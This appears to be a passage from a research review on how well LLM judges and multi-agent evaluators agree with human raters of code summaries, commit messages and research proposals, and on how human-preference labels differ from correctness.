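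He and colleagues first re-examined the best judge from each original study. When GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, its Krippendorff's alpha with the median human score was 0.75. This was slightly below the matched human baseline of 0.78, but above the alpha of 0.69 among the six raters, which had made GPT-4 appear better than people. The original judges scored below the matched baseline in all nine combinations of material, criterion and language, though the shortfall on readability could be due to chance.

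GPT-4's advantage on the disputed messages also shrank against the matched baseline. Its alpha was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters and 0.57 for that baseline, and the remaining difference could be chance.

Matching the baseline did not make the comparison fair for the disputed code summaries. On how fully a summary covers the code, GPT-4 Turbo's alpha in the low-consensus group was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched baseline was about zero. But a summary enters that group because its raters disagreed, so each rater's agreement with the others is bound to be low, whereas the judge's score did not affect the grouping.

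To measure this effect, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and used the other two to determine which summaries were disputed. The human judge also seemed to beat the raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent lead on disputed summaries is therefore not evidence that it judges better than the raters.

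### Frontier models and panels of agents

He and colleagues then tested three recent models as single-prompt judges, along with two multi-agent evaluators. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate scored reports and then negotiate a joint score. SE-Jury combines the verdicts of several judging strategies. Both evaluators ran on GPT-5.4-mini because they needed more than ten rounds of calls per item and a frontier model would have cost too much.

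The next table shows each judge's alpha with the pooled human scores. "Coverage" is how fully a Python summary covers the code, and "reasons" is how well a commit message explains the change. The table omits the low-consensus readability group, which has only nine items.

| Criterion and group | Matched human | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
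| Coverage, all | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Coverage, high | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Coverage, partial | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Coverage, low | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Reasons, all | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Reasons, high | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Reasons, partial | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
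| Reasons, low | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| Readability, all | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Readability, high | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Readability, partial | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Compared with people, the judges did worst on the items where people agreed. Some of the very low figures for reasons reflect lopsided scores in the high-consensus group, where a few mismatches sharply lower alpha. But no judge came close to the human baseline on coverage either when the human scores were unanimous. The judges beat the baseline on the disputed summaries, where the human "judge" had also seemed to beat it.

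The multi-agent evaluators did well on readability, where their scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human baseline, while the three frontier models fell well short. To find out whether the extra steps caused this, we need GPT-5.4-mini as a single-prompt judge. He and colleagues include it in a separate comparison, which uses a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA):

HCA = Σ w_i (R_i − J_i) / Σ w_i (R_i − H_i)

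For item i, J_i is the average distance between the judge's score and the human scores, and H_i is the average distance between two human scores. R_i is the expected distance between the human scores and a score drawn at random in the proportions people used overall. The weight w_i is R_i − H_i, or zero if that is negative, so items people agree on count most. An HCA of 0 means the judge is no closer to people than random scores are, and 1 means it is as close as people are to each other.

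On readability, the single-prompt judge had an HCA of 0.99, against 1.13 for CodeVisionary and 1.09 for SE-Jury, and the margins of error overlap widely. The base model probably explains most of CodeVisionary's and SE-Jury's success on readability. Across all nine combinations, CodeVisionary scored higher than the single-prompt judge on six, and SE-Jury did so on four. CodeVisionary's only clear gains were on the conciseness of summaries, in both languages. SE-Jury was clearly worse than the single-prompt judge on the conciseness of summaries in both languages and on the reasons in commit messages.

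These results undermine the usual evidence for human-level grading. The original commit-message study concluded that GPT-4 was comparable to people because its correlation with their average rating was close to the correlation between two people. Against a fair baseline, neither newer models nor more agents consistently brought judges up to the level of one more human rater.

However, the matched baseline can't show whether the panel was right. A held-out rater probably shares the panel's habits and mistakes, so that person can predict the panel's ratings better than a judge that is more often right. The baseline therefore shows only whether a judge could replace a member of the panel.

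Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of substitution in *AltRA-Test* by replacing one of every three human labels with a model's label. A model passed if alpha fell by no more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. On one image dataset that also had known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

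The test works less well when raters hold different views. In simulations with a large and a small group of raters, a model that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the people. On a real dataset about conversation safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

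### Two models agree more than two people

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared research proposals from four AI systems in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. Two researchers ranked the proposals on ten topics by five criteria, including novelty and feasibility, and could declare ties. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the proposals. On 150 comparisons between the team's own system and the others, the two models gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, while the two researchers did so only 44% of the time. A researcher and a model agreed 64 to 65% of the time.

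Ties account for much of the gap that can make the models look almost twice as dependable as the people. One researcher declared a tie in 30 to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and both models did so in at most 17%. In 46% of the comparisons, one researcher declared a tie and the other picked a winner, which doesn't count as exact agreement. On clarity, the two researchers agreed exactly only 20% of the time, but they never picked opposite winners.

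Ma and colleagues therefore also report how often two judges do not pick opposite winners. The rate was 90% for the two people and 93% for the two models, which makes them look equally consistent. But this measure rewards ties, since a judge who always declares a tie never contradicts anyone. The published figures imply that when both people picked a winner, they chose opposite ones at least 18% of the time, compared with about 8% for the models. So the people probably disagreed more, though by much less than the gap between 82% and 44%. This comparison is based on 15 contradictions between the people and ten between the models.

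Higher agreement with people doesn't mean the models are better judges of research, because the models and the people may share the same taste. Nobody had carried out the proposed studies, so there were no results to check either group's judgments against.

### Fact-checking a popular answer

Suppose someone asks how to store homemade garlic oil. Response A is a friendly recipe with serving ideas and says the oil keeps for a month in a cupboard. Response B says in two plain sentences to keep the oil in the fridge and use it within a few days, because the bacteria that cause botulism can grow in garlic oil at room temperature. Ten people compare the responses without looking anything up. Seven choose A, so the reference label is A.

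A single-prompt judge picks A for its warmth and detail, and its verdict counts as correct. An agentic evaluator splits both responses into claims and searches for each one. It finds food-safety guidance that contradicts A's claim about keeping the food in the cupboard for a month and supports B's warning about botulism. The evaluator picks B, and its verdict counts as an error even though every step worked.

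When people prefer the incorrect response in many of a test's pairs, measuring agreement with people can reverse the ranking of two evaluators. Suppose people prefer the correct response in 80 of 100 pairs and the incorrect one in the other 20. A single-prompt judge picks the correct response in 70 of the 80 and in none of the 20. An agentic evaluator picks it in 74 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. The agentic evaluator is correct more often, in 89 pairs against 70, but it agrees with people less often, in 79 pairs against 90.

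| Evaluator | Matches people's preference | Picks the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt judge | 90% | 70% |
| Agentic evaluator | 79% | 89% |

People's actual preferences also differ from correctness scores. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people declared ties in 39 of 96 comparisons between answers. In the other 57, they picked the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%). A model assigned those scores, so some of the 16 conflicts may be scoring errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors lowered people's overall ratings much less than some other faults did.

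### Predicting preference and grading correctness

If the aim is to predict people's preferences, choosing B is an error. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots its customers will pick needs to know that seven in ten prefer the friendly recipe. Human judgment defines the right label on questions of tone or layout, where there is no other truth to check against. Omar and colleagues argue that the same is true of response quality in general. An evaluator that overrules people on such questions only substitutes another preference for theirs. To predict preferences, the developer should have the evaluator give search results less weight or not search at all.

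If the aim is to grade correctness, choosing B is an improvement, and the seven votes measure how persuasive the false claim was. A developer who trained a chatbot on the label would reward it for dangerous advice. If developers chose an evaluator by its agreement with such labels, they would reject the one that caught the error.

The two positions are closer if the voters didn't know about botulism. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier research in which people's judgments of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgments of overall quality. The seven voters may therefore have chosen A because they thought it was correct. If so, some would switch to B after reading the guidance, and the label is a noisy measure of what informed people would prefer, so the label-noise formulas apply. But *Diverging Preferences* finds that people also disagree about format, level of detail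 and when a chatbot should refuse. More facts wouldn't settle most of those disagreements.

A test can serve both aims if it separates the two kinds of label. *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, records whether each label is a human preference or a benchmark's reference choice. Researchers can grade correctness by giving labellers the evidence the evaluator found and having them judge again without seeing its verdict. They should include a random sample of the pairs on which the evaluator and the original label agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss cases where both were wrong.
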